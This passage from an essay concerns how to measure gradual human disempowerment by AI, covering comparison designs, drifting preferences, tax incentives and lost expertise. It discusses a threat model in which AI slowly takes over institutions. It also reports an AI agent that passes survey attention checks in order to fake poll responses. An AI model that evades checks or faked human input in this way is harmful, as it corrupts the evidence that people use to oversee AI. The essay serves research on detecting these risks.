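The argument from speed is also weaker than the 22 doublings suggest. If more capable AI quickly reduces people's influence, the index will fall by more than half a point a year and researchers will notice sooner. If the index falls by only half a point a year, society has longer to respond. The dangerous case is a delayed effect, in which AI takes over most of the work but institutions keep serving people out of habit or because the law requires it, and then stop within a few years.

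### Finding a comparison

AI has spread unevenly, so evaluators may still find comparison groups even though anyone with an internet connection can often use a new chatbot on the day it is released. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) reports that low-income countries accounted for less than 1% of visits to generative AI websites in March 2024. Countries whose languages are common in AI training data have adopted AI at about twice the rate of others. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) found that workers in 35 European countries were more likely to use generative AI if their jobs were suited to it. The strength of this relationship varied about ninefold, from very weak in Romania and Portugal to strong in Norway. But Norway differs from Romania in many other ways, so comparing the two has the weakness that LaLonde exposed in studies of job training.

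Researchers can make a cleaner comparison when a company releases a tool in some countries before others. In 2023 the petition website Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada full access to an AI writing tool 11 weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) uses *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change in Australian petitions from the change in the other countries. If petitions grew by 60 words in the countries with the tool and by 6 in Australia, for example, the estimated effect would be 54 words. The method assumes that petitions in both groups of countries would have changed in parallel without the tool, as they had before the launch.

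The median petition grew by about 54 words, or 49%, and the average similarity between petitions rose by 23%. More than half of the petitions written with access to the tool were AI-generated. Independent raters thought petitions by people with access were better written and more persuasive. But the share that attracted a comment within 30 days fell by a statistically insignificant 2.5 percentage points, and the study found no sign that outcomes had improved.

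One possible explanation is that petitions compete for limited attention, so nobody gains an advantage if everyone's petition becomes more persuasive. A trial on a few users might have missed this spillover. But the comparison between countries lasted only 11 weeks, until Australia got the tool, and people in all four countries could already use ChatGPT, so it measured the effect of adding one tool rather than the effect of AI in general.

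Analysts also have to be careful when places adopt AI at different times. *Certificates without Electrons* (2026), a study of AI's demand for electricity, explains that standard methods can use regions that already have AI as controls for those that adopt it later. Suppose AI lowers people's influence by 1 point in its first year and another 3 points in its second:

| | Change in 2022 | Change in 2023 |
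|---|---|---|
| Region A, adopts in 2022 | −1 | −3 |
| Region B, adopts in 2023 | 0 | −1 |

In 2023 region B loses 2 fewer points of influence than region A, so an analyst who used A as the control would conclude that AI had raised influence in B by 2 points. Analysts can avoid this error by comparing each group of adopters only with regions that have not yet adopted AI and then combining the results, but this method stops working once every region has adopted it.

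If AI affects everyone, researchers can still compare people who are more and less exposed to it. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) compares university courses where students could easily use AI to do their work with courses where they could not, before and after ChatGPT's release. This comparison misses any effect that is the same in both kinds of course.

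Government policy can create contrasts too, but they may not last. Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked for about a month in 2023. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while people increasingly used tools to evade the block.

These studies are good evidence that researchers can measure many local effects of AI, but they help much less with effects that pass between countries. A state that delays AI may still have to cut taxes, wages or consultation to keep up with rivals that did not delay, so it cannot serve as an untreated society for comparison.

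### When people's preferences change

Kulveit and colleagues judge a system's alignment by how well it satisfies what people want, so it can become better aligned by giving people more of what they want or by getting them to want less.

Suppose 70% of a town's residents want a say in its budget and 35% have one, so half of those who want a say have it. After ten years in which AI draws up the budget, only 20% still want a say and 15% have one. Three-quarters of those who want a say now have it, although the share of residents with a say has fallen by more than half. Measured against the 70% who wanted a say at the start, the town meets only 21% of the demand. Claude users gave high approval to some conversations with disempowerment potential, which suggests that people may not object to such a change.

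Economists have a similar problem when they compare output between years and prices have changed. They can value both years' output at the old prices and then at the new ones, and trust the comparison more if the results agree. Researchers could likewise judge institutions by people's earlier preferences and then by their later ones. If the two judgments conflict, as in the town, researchers could at least report the conflict. They could also use measures that don't depend on approval, such as whether residents can still overturn a decision.

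Earlier preferences should not always override later ones. Many people once opposed votes for women, and few would now judge a government by that preference. Drifting preferences are one danger, but Sahoo (2026) warns of the opposite one in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, that AI systems built around the values of 2026 could go on governing people who have changed their minds.

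Researchers disagree even about how much political influence ordinary people had before AI. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and reported in 2014 that average citizens had almost no independent influence over policy. Critics answered that middle-income and rich Americans had agreed on about 90% of the questions, and that when they disagreed, the rich got their way only slightly more often. If Gilens and Page are right, ordinary Americans had little political influence for AI to take away. Their study also shows that researchers can measure influence over policy well enough for others to challenge the findings.

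### When AI answers the survey

AI can also corrupt the measurements. In November 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood published tests of an AI agent that fills in online surveys. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, questions researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents. Westwood estimated that between 10 and 52 fake responses, at about five cents each, could have changed the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 American election. He did not measure how often such fake responses occur in real surveys.

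Real respondents use AI as well. Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero asked people on a popular research platform whether they had used it to answer open-ended survey questions, and 34% said they had. The researchers also found that AI-written answers were more uniform and more positive than answers people wrote before ChatGPT existed.

Such contamination could hide the decline in the imaginary index. Suppose 50% of people feel they have a say, the true figure falls by half a point a year, and 60% of AI-written answers are "yes". If the share of AI-written answers grows by 5 percentage points a year, they add about half a point a year to the total, so the survey shows no change. Collecting more responses from the same source would not help, because the bias grows along with the decline.

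Governments have the same problem with public comments. In 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used an early language model to submit 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which pays for poorer people's health care. The generated comments made up more than half of the total, and people who tried to distinguish them from human-written ones did no better than chance. Weiss then told the officials, who removed the generated comments.

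Researchers can protect some measurements, at some expense. They can interview people in person at addresses chosen at random, or use tax, court and payroll records, which do not depend on survey answers. But no instrument measures influence as directly as air monitors measure CFC-11. Researchers also increasingly use AI to classify the evidence they collect. If they use a company's model to judge that company's effect on society, they need people to check a random sample of the model's ratings.

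### Many beneficiaries and no single switch

A few chemical companies made most CFCs, but employers, investors and customers in every industry can gain from replacing people with AI. Many of the workers who lose influence also benefit from lower prices as customers. Kulveit and colleagues expect decision-makers at every level to face pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist to lose out to those who do not.

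The supply of AI is fairly concentrated, which gives governments some control over it. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the American government has shown that it can make a company switch off its models. But such controls cut off useful applications along with harmful ones, just as banning refrigerators to eliminate their CFCs would have cut off refrigeration.

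Taxes are more selective. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate above 25% and equipment and software at about 5%. Suppose a worker would do a job for $45,000 after tax and an AI service needs $55,000 of computing and other resources to do it:

| | Cost of worker | Cost of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Labour taxed at 25%, AI at 5% | $60,000 | $57,900 |
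| Both taxed at 20% | $56,250 | $68,750 |

The unequal taxes lead the company to choose AI even though it uses more resources. Equal taxes would reverse the decision. If the AI service needed only $5,000 of resources, no plausible tax would save the job, so tax policy works best early and only where AI and human labor cost about the same.

### When the client loses its own judgement

Governments that no longer depend on ordinary taxpayers may lose the motive to act on a field's findings, and Sahoo argues that they could also lose the competence. In his account, officials treat human deliberation as a wasteful delay and hand more decisions to AI, and the staff who could have questioned those decisions leave or fall out of practice. Once expertise drops below a threshold, rebuilding it costs more than any institution will spend.

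In Sahoo's simulations, institutions reach that threshold in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years if people can formally contest decisions and governments reserve some attention for important problems. These estimates are weak evidence because they come from assumptions about how fast expertise decays rather than from data on real institutions. The collapses simulated in World3 were also weak evidence because they came from the model's assumptions.

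There is some evidence that people lose skills when AI helps them. In a 2025 paper, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish clinics who examined patients' bowels for growths that can become cancerous. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced an AI detection system and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so the drop may have other causes, and a perceptual skill is different from the ability to govern.

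Institutions can deliberately keep skills in use, and Sahoo proposes protecting budgets for long-term work and requiring human deliberation for some important decisions. But a government has to adopt such measures while it still has the competence and motive to do so.

### Learning when failure is permanent

Epidemiologists learned from one outbreak after another, and market designers repaired auctions that had gone wrong. Society could not learn this way from permanently losing control of its institutions, because it would have no second attempt. Past governments and economies that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed because they still depended on people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could end that dependence.

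Tests on separate offices could miss what happens when AI changes every office at once. The usual approach is to learn from parts that can fail safely. For example, a city can test whether its planning office could still work without AI, and a company can reverse a bad staffing decision. Ozone scientists took this approach by measuring reactions in a laboratory, but they did not foresee the reactions on icy clouds that produced the ozone hole. People could repair the damage only because chlorine slowly leaves the stratosphere.

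If waiting is dangerous, governments can also act on weaker evidence. The 7.3-year wait requires 95% confidence and a 90% chance of detecting a real decline. If a government accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm when there is no decline, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one, the 3.3 in the formula would fall to about 1.7 and the wait to 4.7 years. More false alarms are acceptable if the response is inexpensive and reversible, such as an inquiry, but not if it is a ban on useful technology. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans while scientists still disagreed about the damage, but a mistaken ban would have cost little because substitutes were available.

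### Two opposite objections

Aligned AI advisers might do the field's research faster without making it unnecessary, because they would also need data and comparisons to know what was happening. Some people doubt that the field is needed, arguing that such advisers could warn us when we were losing influence and work out what to do. This assumes that developers can build them and that people can tell whether they are trustworthy.

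The objection also assumes that good advice is enough to change what people do. An adviser could correctly tell a company that every company would be better off if none replaced its staff, but the company would still gain by replacing its own. AI representatives might negotiate binding agreements that people could not reach alone, but some authority would have to enforce them. *AI #197*, an online newsletter, reports that many people oppose handing the future to AI but expect strong forces to push society that way even if the AI is aligned.

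Critics say that the problem is political because companies and governments will choose who benefits from AI, and that better measurements will not change their interests. The Norwegian metalworkers gained influence because they had a union that could act. The Trump administration stopped counting climate damage after decades of research on it.

The political objection depends on people already knowing enough about what is happening and which policies would preserve their influence. That is doubtful, because even economists who want to protect workers disagree about whether taxes, public ownership of AI or limits on its use would protect them. The objection also depends on knowledge doing little to change who has power, but the metalworkers used research to decide what to demand, and measurements of CFC-11 made the illegal production harder to deny. The objection is strongest where the remedy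 is already clear and powerful people oppose it, because another study could give them an excuse to delay.
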